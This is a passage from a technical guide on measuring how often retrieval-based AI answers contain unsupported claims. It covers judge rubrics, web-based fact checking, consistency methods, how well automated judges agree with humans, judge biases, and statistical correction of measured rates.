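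Such short instructions don't cover several cases. There is no label for abstentions, and an answer that only says "I don't know" adds no facts but isn't supported by the evidence either. If the prompt's fields for "Evidence (if any)" and a reference answer are both empty, GPT-5 can only rely on what it learned in training, so it measures factuality instead of faithfulness.

*HumaniBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, uses a scale from 0 (no hallucination) to 100 (entirely hallucinated). The score depends on both how much of the answer is unsupported and how serious each error is. A score of 20 could therefore mean one serious error or several trivial ones, and it can't be converted into a share of claims or answers. The rubric also lets the judge check the answer against either the source or "known facts", so it's unclear how to score the library's £5 limit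 from the first section, which was true but missing from the source.

A rubric for measuring faithfulness could go roughly as follows:

1. Use only the supplied passages as evidence, even if they seem wrong or out of date.
2. Read the answer one sentence at a time, and copy out every phrase that the passages contradict or don't contain.
3. Next to each phrase, quote the closest text from the passages, or write "none".
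4. Skip advice that depends on no fact. Skip a statement that the passages lack some information, if they do lack it.
5. Label the answer "abstained" if it only declines, "unsupported" if step 2 produced any phrases, and "supported" otherwise.

The list of phrases lets a person check a verdict in seconds, and it makes the judge look for problems before choosing a label. It takes longer to generate than a single word, and it may be incomplete. In a long answer, the judge may copy out the first two problems and miss the third. The answer still gets the right label, but the list can't be used to calculate a claim-level rate.

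Examples can make a judge's rules clearer. Tamber and colleagues saw limitations in existing detectors and developed FaithJudge, which prompts the judge with examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. Vectara now uses it for a second leaderboard covering summaries, question answering and text written from data.

Chen, Asai and colleagues needed fast verdicts because they used them as the reward for training a model. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with retrieved documents in a single call, and processed answers two to four times as fast as a method that checks each claim. But it checked only for contradictions, so it passed anything the documents didn't mention. A team that used this design to measure faithfulness would miss every unsupported claim that is absent from the source.

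### Checking against the web

An assistant that answers from memory has no fixed source, so the judge has to find its own evidence. OpenAI did this in two ways for GPT-5. The first used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for minor and major errors. The chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results for models that could also search the web themselves:

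| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI compared each new model with the one it replaced. The claim-level rate was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the answer-level rate was 78% lower. The same rates were 26% and 44% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o.

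The claim-level column counts every error, but the answer-level column counts only major ones. According to the chart, gpt-5-thinking made about 34 errors per 100 answers, yet fewer than 5 of those answers had a major error. Most of its errors must have been minor, unless the major ones were heavily concentrated in a few answers. The last column helps identify models that avoid errors by saying less. It implies that gpt-5-main made about 16% fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o, which probably explains some of the drop in its answer-level rate.

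OpenAI tested the grader by having people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. If so, 75% understates its accuracy. However, the people saw only the extracted claims, so the test couldn't reveal any that the grader had missed. OpenAI also doesn't report how many claims were judged or what share were wrong. Without that share, raw agreement is hard to interpret, as it is with human graders.

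The second evaluation used public prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long, detailed answers. OpenAI's o3 model did the grading in two steps:

1. It listed the relevant factual claims in the answer.
2. It received the claims in groups of ten, along with the prompt and the full answer, and searched the web for evidence, with at most three searches per claim. It marked each claim true, false or unsure, and gave links and excerpts.

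In the second step, if the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the original answer, the grader should assume that the extraction was faulty and not count an error. In these tests, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web access. Because o3 graded both models' answers, any bias toward its own writing would probably have narrowed the gap.

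It isn't clear how OpenAI counted claims marked "unsure", and the choice can change the error rate a lot. With 7 true claims, 1 false and 2 unsure, the error rate is 10% if unsure claims count as correct, 12.5% if they are excluded, and 30% if they count as errors.

Web evidence also changes over time, and a search may find a page that makes the same mistake as the answer. Saving the pages makes the test repeatable. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each training prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three, mainly to save time. They accepted that the saved pages might not contain all the evidence. For a service that answers from documents, a web search is the wrong test because it would pass a true claim that the documents don't contain.

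### How OpenAI's test changed in 2026

For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI still used representative prompts and a grader with web access. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had errors in fewer than 1% of its claims in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. For the next major release, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* instead reports results on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. On those prompts, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error.

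In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. It attributed the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer, which is the effect of answer length described in the first section. If the first figure means a 23% drop in the claim-level error rate, and errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would need to make roughly a quarter more claims per answer for both figures to hold.

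For GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI reported whether an answer contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures and warns against reading the results as error rates in production, because the tested conversations are especially prone to errors. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), keeps the section on flagged cases.

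The 2025 and 2026 figures can't be compared directly, because the prompts changed from typical to difficult and the answer-level measure changed from major errors to any error. Using old failures also tends to favor the newer model, because its predecessors are known to have gotten those questions wrong. Measuring repeated errors is still worth doing on a team's own file of past failures, because checking for a specified error is easier for the judge.

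Published rates can also change without any announced change of method. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination benchmark. Without that number, outsiders can't work out whether chance could explain a drop from 4.2% to 2%.

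### Comparing repeated answers

Consistency checks need no source and no web search. They ask the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero and treat disagreement as a warning sign. SelfCheckGPT, for example, compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt. Semantic entropy, a measure published in 2024, puts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each one entails the other. In its simplest form, the measure is

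*H* = −Σ *p_c* ln *p_c*

where *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If five say that a loan lasts three weeks, three say four weeks and two say one month, *H* is 1.03. A long answer contains many facts and will rarely match another one completely, so the method first splits it into claims and asks questions about each.

Repeated errors pass this test, as the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues suggested. If the model reads "renew it once" as "renew it twice" every time, all ten answers agree and *H* is 0. *MetaRAG*, by Sok, Luz and Haddam, makes the same point about SelfCheckGPT.

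Another reason sampling is a poor way to measure faithfulness is that the calculation doesn't use the source. A model that always adds the £5 limit from its training data gets a perfect score for consistency. If a user asks for one event at the library this week and the page lists ten, ten samples might name ten different events. All would be supported, but *H* would be 2.3, the highest value possible for ten answers. High entropy can still help a team decide which answers people should read first.

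### Rewording each claim

Sok and colleagues use variation differently. Their method, MetaRAG, splits an answer into claims and has a model write several versions of each, some with the same meaning and some with the opposite meaning. A second model then checks every version against the retrieved passages. If the original claim is supported, the passages should support the versions with the same meaning and contradict the opposites. The program gives each verdict a penalty:

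| Verdict on the version | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contradicted | 1 | 0 |

A claim's score is its average penalty, and the answer's score is the highest score of any claim in it. For example, an answer might falsely claim that a DVD is due back after ten days when the source gives one week. Two rewordings of the claim each get a penalty of 1 because the source contradicts them. The opposite, "A DVD is not due back after ten days", also gets 1 because the source supports it. But if the model writes "A DVD is due back after thirty days" as the other opposite, the source contradicts that too, so the penalty is 0 and the claim scores 0.75 instead of 1. This problem is likely to come up often because numbers have no single opposite.

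Claims absent from the source are more troublesome. If the passages contain nothing about a £5 limit, the right verdict on every version is "not sure", and the claim scores exactly 0.5. Sok and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.5, but they flag answers that exceed it in one place and answers that reach it in another. Under the first rule, a judge that made no mistakes would pass every absent claim, so a team using the method should set the threshold a little below 0.5.

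### Cost and detail

These are approximate costs for checking one answer with five claims:

| Design | Work per answer | What the team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | One run of a small model | One score |
| Rubric for the whole answer | One model call | A label, and quoted phrases if the rubric asks for them |
| Split and verify | 6 calls (1 to extract, 5 to verify) | A label for each claim |
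| Yu and colleagues' two passes, with three groups of sentences | About 21 calls | A label and the relevant source sentences for each claim |
| OpenAI's two-step web check | 2 calls and up to 15 searches | A label, links and excerpts for each claim |
| MetaRAG, with two versions of each kind | About 31 calls | A score for each claim |
| Semantic entropy, with ten samples | Ten generated answers and up to 90 comparisons | One measure of how much the answers vary |

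Splitting 2,000 answers into claims and verifying each claim separately would take about 12,000 calls, and more if the answers are longer. Verifying all of an answer's claims in one call, as RAGAS does, cuts the total to 4,000. Calls that include the full source also cost more than calls that include a single passage.

A team that needs only an answer-level rate can usually use a rubric and one judge call per answer. Labeling each claim with evidence is necessary for a claim-level rate, and it is also worthwhile when someone has to work out why a template fails. It may be enough to label claims only in the answers that the rubric check flags and in a random sample of those it passes. The judge's model version, instructions and threshold should stay the same for every template, because a change in any of them can be mistaken for a change in the answers.

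## How well automated checkers agree with people

Researchers test an automated checker by running it on answers that people have already labeled. The results depend heavily on which answers they choose, and a checker that looks almost perfect on one set can do badly on another.

### Natural and artificial hallucinations

Chen and colleagues designed TRIVIA+ around seven requirements for testing detectors fairly. A benchmark should have:

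1. hallucinations that models produced while trying to answer properly
2. test labels that people have checked
3. long source documents
4. training labels with realistic mistakes, for detectors that learn from examples
5. both contradicted claims and claims absent from the source
6. answers from several models
7. several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks the researchers reviewed met all seven criteria. TRIVIA+ takes its questions and documents from five existing datasets, which include web searches, Wikipedia and medical texts. Three models wrote the answers: Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7b and a commercial model that the researchers can't name for legal reasons. To find more hallucinations, the researchers kept only questions where the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. About 35% of the 3,224 answers are unfaithful, but because of this selection,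 the rate isn't typical for these models.

The usual score for a detector is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are unsupported, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are some of the F1 scores on three datasets:

| Detector | HaluEval (artificial) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
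|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on labeled answers | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Plain judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Same judge, shown three examples | 82.8% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 86.9% | 34.6% | 67.5% |

GPT-3.5 was prompted to write wrong answers for HaluEval. The detector trained on them probably learned to recognize their style, which doesn't help it catch errors a model makes without being told to.

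Part of the fall in F1 occurs because the score depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that flagged every answer would score 67% on HaluEval, where half the answers are wrong, but only 52% on TRIVIA+. The trained detector's accuracy also fell, though, from 99.6% to 72.7%, so most of the contrast is real. A team that tests its judge on errors it asked a model to insert will probably overrate the judge.

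The plain judge did about as well as the trained detector on TRIVIA+, but it overcounted unsupported answers. Its recall was 82% and its precision was 60%. Of 100 answers, about 35 would be unsupported. The judge would catch 29 of those and wrongly flag 19 others, so the measured rate would be 48%. Every detector did worse on long documents. The plain judge's F1 was 71% for sources under 1,000 characters and 62% for those over 5,000, while the trained detector's dropped from 73% to 50%.

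Judges newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet can do better on some material. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three newer judges with two annotators, who each labeled about 100 claims. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6. For the same answers, a team using Grok would therefore tend to report a lower rate of unsupported claims than a team using GPT-5.2.

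### Labels that came from another judge

Human labels are expensive, but testing a judge against another model's labels instead can make it look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues scored the three-example judge against labels from a language model that was right only about 75% of the time. Its F1 appeared to be 92.9%, compared with 69.2% on the human labels, because the judge and the labeling model made many of the same mistakes, which the test counted as correct.

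Random mistakes in the labels have the opposite effect. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered the plain judge's F1 from 69.4% to 60.9%, although its verdicts hadn't changed. Errors in the training labels lowered the trained detector's F1 by less, from 66.3% to between 63% and 64%.

### Showing the judge marked examples

*FaithBench* (2024) tests detectors on ten models' summaries of 75 articles, in which people marked the hallucinations. The test is deliberately hard, using articles on which existing detectors disagreed most. Detectors were right only around half the time, but the paper warns that these results don't show how they would rank on ordinary summaries.

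Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's original leaderboard, on FaithBench and three other datasets. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 50%. On FaithBench, HHEM scored 52.6% when it checked whole summaries and 66.7% when it checked separate claims. The first figure somewhat understates HHEM's accuracy, because the articles were selected partly based on its disagreements with other detectors. But its average over all four datasets was still only 66% for whole summaries and 67% for claims.

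Their replacement, FaithJudge, has a model judge a summary after showing it the other nine summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations people marked in them. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% with the best standard prompt. With GPT-4o, it rose from 65.9% to 79.5%. The examples probably help because they concern the same article. Chen and colleagues gave their judge three examples from other questions, which made almost no difference.

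The individual counts are more informative than the 84%:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted (contradicted or unsupported) | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign (absent from the article but supported by general knowledge) | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

Only the "Unwanted" and "Consistent" rows count toward the 84%. Among those summaries, people found 66% unsupported and FaithJudge flagged 58%, so FaithJudge undercounted, whereas the plain judge on TRIVIA+ overcounted. Under a strict faithfulness rule, the "Benign" summaries are also unsupported, as is the library's £5 limit. Counting these summaries as errors lowers FaithJudge's sensitivity to 74%.

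FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking. It ordered 6 of the 45 pairs of models differently from people, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard. Some of those 16 disagreements may come from the leaderboard's wider set of articles rather than from HHEM.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these results, and says it built its leaderboards because its customers care about hallucinations. But the paper describes the weaknesses of Vectara's own detector and gives the counts that show FaithJudge's errors.

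The method suits prompt testing fairly well because every template is tested on the same questions. For each question, people can mark several answers produced with early templates, and the judge can use those marked answers to check answers from later templates. New holdout questions would need new marked answers.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared RAGAS faithfulness scores, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, with scores from two experts. Each expert independently scored 50 answers from 0 (no claim supported) to 1 (every claim supported).

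| | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 and RAGAS | Expert 2 and RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% | Not reported |

The correlations show that RAGAS tends to give low scores to the same answers as the experts do. They don't show that it gets the rate right, as the formula makes clear:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²)

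*xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the expert's and the judge's scores for answer *i*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages. Because the formula subtracts each average and divides by each spread, a judge can be consistently too lenient and still correlate perfectly with the expert. Suppose an expert finds 40%, 20% and 0% of the claims unsupported in three answers, and a judge finds 20%, 10% and 0%. The correlation is 1, even though the judge's rates are half the expert's.

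In this study, RAGAS gave an average score of 0.764, and the experts gave 0.745 and 0.701. RAGAS found about 24% of claims unsupported, compared with 26% and 30% for the experts. An error of 2 to 6 points may be tolerable for a rough estimate, but it could hide the difference between two good templates.

Levy and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.92 between the first expert and RAGAS after splitting the scores into two groups at 0.5. This kappa measures agreement on whether at least about half of an answer's claims are supported. An answer with one unsupported claim in five would pass this cutoff, but it would count as a failure when measuring the share of answers with any unsupported claim.

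The researchers say that 50 answers are too few to validate a ranking of their 122 configurations. To examine close cases, they had two language-model annotators compare pairs of answers from 12 configurations, most of which had similar RAGAS scores. The annotators called 79% of the comparisons ties, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. A small difference in RAGAS scores is therefore weak evidence that one configuration is better.

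An automated judge's average score can also match people's even when its scores for individual answers differ. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a chatbot for questions about student policies, people gave the answers an average of 1.632 out of 2 for how well the retrieved text supported them. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.667, but kappa was only 0.40. It scored some answers too high and others too low, and these errors nearly canceled in the average, which might not happen with a different template.

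### One repair, three judges

The choice of judge can determine whether a change looks worthwhile. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) examined 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against the source, then deleted the unsupported ones, replaced them with source text or had a model rewrite them. Three judges using the same prompt labeled the answers before and after the changes.

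| Judge | Flagged before repair | Flagged after rewriting | Fall in points | Clean answers it passed before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 65.2% | 28.38 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 20.85 | 21.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 1.53 | 2.3% |

Rewriting looks successful by Qwen's verdicts but hardly effective by Gemma's. The last column largely explains the difference. Gemma passed only 4 of the 176 answers in which human annotators had found nothing wrong. At that rate, if rewriting turned 100 bad answers into good ones, Gemma would be expected to pass about 2 of them.

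The detector had wrongly flagged those 176 answers, so they may have been harder to judge than most clean answers, and the annotators may have missed some errors in them. Even so, Qwen and Llama also marked about three-quarters of them as failing, so none of the three judges gives a believable rate for this material.

Qwen had another advantage because it had also selected the claims for the program to repair, so the repairs removed the problems it had flagged. Something similar can happen when a team edits a template until the output passes its judge. Part of the improvement may be specific to that judge, and a different judge or a human grader would find a smaller improvement.

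The repairs ranked in the same order under all three judges. Deleting claims lowered the rate most, followed by replacing them and then rewriting them. Mulakkayala and colleagues trust this order more than any of the percentages. The order may still be a poor guide to which repair is best for readers, because deletion kept only 64% of the text and nobody measured how useful the answers were.

### Abstentions mistaken for hallucinations

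A judge can also count a good refusal as an error. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 93 questions about the text, tables and images in research papers. Its program labels each reply a "statement" or an "abstention" by matching it to the most similar of a small set of labeled examples. It then counts any statement that lacks a required phrase from the reference answer as a hallucination. A refusal mislabeled as a statement can therefore count as a hallucination, as can an accurate but incomplete answer.

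A reviewer checked a sample of 48 replies and found that the program had treated phrases such as "the provided excerpt does not contain" as statements, and so as hallucinations. This happened in 2 of the 18 sampled replies from one group of systems. The phrase does read like a statement about the excerpt, and the labeled examples evidently included nothing similar enough to it. The researchers later added more examples.

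The reviewer's average agreement with the hallucination labels was 4.53 out of 5, but the reviewer saw the program's verdict before rating it, which tends to raise agreement.

Mistaking abstentions for unsupported claims is especially a problem when comparing templates, because templates often dictate how the model should decline. Suppose two templates each lead the model to decline 20 of 100 questions. The first uses "I cannot answer", which the judge always recognizes as an abstention, and the second uses "The excerpt does not contain this information", which the judge recognizes only half the time. The second template's measured rate of unsupported claims would be 10 percentage points higher across all questions asked, even though users learn the same thing from either wording. A team can catch this with little effort by running the judge on a few dozen known abstentions in each template's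 wording.

### Style and family preferences

Formatting also affects which answers judges prefer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers in which one answer was formatted with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text). People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. Having the judges reason step by step reduced this bias but did not remove it.

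*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests cues that are closer to the wording a template might ask for. It checks whether judges accept false claims that come with an invented citation ("In their 2021 paper, Sokolov et al. documented...") or a confident opening ("It is an indisputable fact that..."). Newer judges still seem to have such problems. Across twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 language-model judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

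The evidence that judges favor their own model is more mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so judges seem to favor their own kind of writing even when the names are hidden. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier studies often confused self-preference with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for the same answers and found no significant preference for any of three model families. In a small counterexample from Tamber and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini-high above itself, while two other judges ranked Gemini first.

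When choosing between templates, a judge's bias toward certain styles is a bigger concern than its bias toward a particular model. If the same model writes the answers under both templates, a judge that favors that model will probably favor both sets about equally, but the templates may still produce different formatting, length and tone. Most of these bias studies asked judges which answer was better, not whether a source supported it, so it is uncertain how much style affects faithfulness labels.

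It can be hard to tell whether a difference in automated scores comes from the answers or from the judge's errors. In an experiment, Levy and colleagues kept the model and the retrieved documents the same and changed only how long the prompt asked the answers to be. The average RAGAS score was 0.82 for concise answers and 0.64 for detailed ones. They attribute the gap to short answers having fewer claims to get wrong, but the score is the share of claims judged to be supported, so having more claims wouldn't lower it by itself. Either the detailed answers contained a larger share of unsupported claims or the judge made more mistakes on them, and only human labels for those answers could show which.

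In an invented example, 10% of the answers are unsupported under each of two templates, but the second template produces tidy headings and a confident tone that make the judge more lenient:

| Template | True rate | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 80% | 95% | 12.5% |
| Formatted | 10% | 60% | 98% | 7.8% |

The formatted template appears to have cut the rate of unsupported claims by more than a third, but only the judge's errors have changed. Removing the formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore it, should help with headings and bullet points but not with tone. The team also needs people to label some answers from each template, because the judge's error rates may differ between templates.

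## Correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors

A judge's mistakes can make the share of answers it flags very different from the share that are unsupported. A team that knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the unsupported share from the flagged share. The calculation is short, but the result depends heavily on the judge's specificity, and a few hundred human labels may be too few to estimate that precisely enough.

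### Working back from the flags

Let *h* be the true answer-level rate, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the unsupported answers and a share 1 − Sp of the supported ones, so the share it flags overall is

*f* = *h* × Se + (1 − *h*)(1 − Sp)

Solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*f* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, that is, if the judge flags a larger share of unsupported answers than of supported ones.

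Suppose a template produces 1,000 answers, 2% of them unsupported, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 49 | 66 |
| Passed | 3 | 931 | 934 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 948 of the 1,000 answers, but its flag rate of 6.6% is over three times the true rate. The correction gives (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%.

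The raw share equals the true rate when *h* is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is 25% for this judge. The judge overcounts when the true rate is below this crossover and undercounts when it is above. This explains why two judges in the previous section erred in opposite directions. The plain judge on TRIVIA+ overcounted because the true rate was 35%, below its crossover of about 62%. FaithJudge undercounted because the true rate was 66%, above its crossover of about 42%.

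### Corrected rates below zero

In practice the team has only estimates of Se and Sp. These are the corrected rates for the same 66 flags under different estimates:

| Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 95% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.8% |
| 85% | 96% | 3.2% |
| 85% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 85% | 93% | −0.5% |

Underestimating the specificity by two points makes the corrected rate negative, while a ten-point error in the sensitivity hardly changes it. A judge with a specificity of 93% would flag 7% of the answers even if all of them were supported, which is more than the 6.6% the judge actually flagged. If the true specificity is 95% and the team estimates it from 100 supported answers, the estimate will be 93% or lower nearly a quarter of the time.

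The Rogan–Gladen correction can produce negative rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) audited four models that recommended films, toys and local businesses, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. A recommendation counted as a hallucination if the title wasn't in the catalog. On the film catalog, the raw rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%. After the correction, three of the four were below zero.

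Ravikumar attributes this to having only three human-labeled titles from outside the film catalog, but the published figures suggest a different cause. They imply that people labeled 43 film titles and that the judge's only mistake was rejecting one of the 40 in the catalog. That makes the estimated false-alarm rate 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so any raw rate below 2.5% becomes negative. If the judge had been right about that title, the correction would have left all four rates unchanged. On the toy catalog, where hallucinations were common, the correction was smaller relative to the raw rates, widening the range from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%.

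Ravikumar chose the judge for its small net bias, the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate on the same items, and kept the raw rates as the main result. Net bias is a better criterion than F1 for this purpose. A program that called every title genuine had an F1 of 0.78, higher than that of one of the real title-matching methods. But net bias depends on how common errors are in the answers. For the judge in the example, it is 4.6 percentage points at a true rate of 2% and zero at 25%, so a judge that looks unbiased on a sample with many bad answers may greatly overcount errors in ordinary answers.

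Researchers commonly report a negative corrected rate as zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to find similar comments by different reviewers of a paper, did this whenever the flagged share fell below 1 − Sp. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the cutoff was 3.2%. With only 94 pairs, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. A reported zero needs an interval beside it, or readers will assume there were no errors. The researchers computed theirs by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the sensitivity and specificity.

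### Why specificity dominates the interval

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the interval. They write about accuracy and treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is specificity here, and the formulas below swap the two. Let *n* be the number of answers the judge labels, and let *m*ₛ and *m*ᵤ be the numbers of supported and unsupported answers in the calibration set. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

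[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*ₛ + *h*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*ᵤ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

This comes from the delta method, which takes the error in each input and multiplies it by how much the result changes when that input changes. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty from the flagged share, the specificity and the sensitivity. With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 supported and 100 unsupported answers, they contribute very unequally:

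| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 0.000062 | 12% |
| Specificity | 0.000456 | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 0.0000005 | 0.1% |

The 95% interval is about ±5.6 percentage points around a rate of 2%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which applies to the 98% of answers that are supported. A one-point error in specificity changes the expected number of false alarms by almost 10, while a one-point error in sensitivity changes the expected number of true flags by 0.2.

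The plain formula is unreliable when samples are small or rates are near zero. Lee and colleagues therefore add one success and one failure to each calibration count, make a similar adjustment to the flagged share, shift the center of the interval slightly, and cut the interval off at zero. In this example, their interval runs from 0% to about 6.8%, so the team learns little more from it than from the raw share of 6.6%.

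Simulations of the method used a judge with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. They covered true rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, with 10,000 repetitions at each rate. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested. Intervals around the raw share almost never contained it, except at a few rates near the point where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

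Since the two kinds of label aren't equally useful, Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of them. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly

*m*ᵤ / *m*ₛ = *f* / (1 − *f*) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]⁻¹

The last factor is the square root of the judge's miss rate divided by its false-alarm rate. The team first labels a small pilot, such as 10 answers of each kind, to estimate the two error rates roughly. In the example, the rule assigns 178 of the 200 labels to supported answers and 22 to unsupported ones, which narrows the interval from ±5.6 to ±4.4 points. To reach ±2.5 points, the team would need to label almost 1,100 supported answers.

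The rule assumes that the team can find as many answers of each kind as it wants. At a true rate of 2%, people would have to read about 5,000 random answers to find 100 unsupported ones. Taking them from the answers the judge flagged would be quicker, but the judge's measured sensitivity would then be 100% whatever its true value. The team could instead use unsupported answers from a weaker template or harder questions, though their errors may be easier or harder for the judge to detect. At low rates, sensitivity matters so little that a rough estimate will usually do.

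The correction also works with more than two labels, which is useful if the judge sometimes mistakes abstentions for unsupported answers. For each true label, the team records how often the judge assigns each possible label. It then arranges those shares in a matrix and multiplies the judge's totals by the inverse of the matrix. Each extra label adds error rates to estimate, which requires more human grading.

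### When people alone would do better

If people had graded 200 randomly chosen answers without a judge, the interval at a true rate of 2% would be about ±1.9 points. That is a third as wide as the ±5.6 points for the judge's corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the judge is worth using. They suppose that a team has a fixed number of human labels for randomly chosen answers and can run the judge on an unlimited number of others. With a large number of human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is at least as precise as human grading alone if

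*h*(1 − *h*)(Se + Sp − 1)² ≥ *h* Se(1 − Se) + (1 − *h*) Sp(1 − Sp)

In the example, the left side is 0.013 and the right side is 0.049, so human grading is better by a wide margin. If the judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported answers, the condition gives these ranges:

| Judge's accuracy on each kind | True rates at which the corrected judge is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
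| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 98% | 2.2% to 97.8% |
| 99% | 1.0% to 99.0% |

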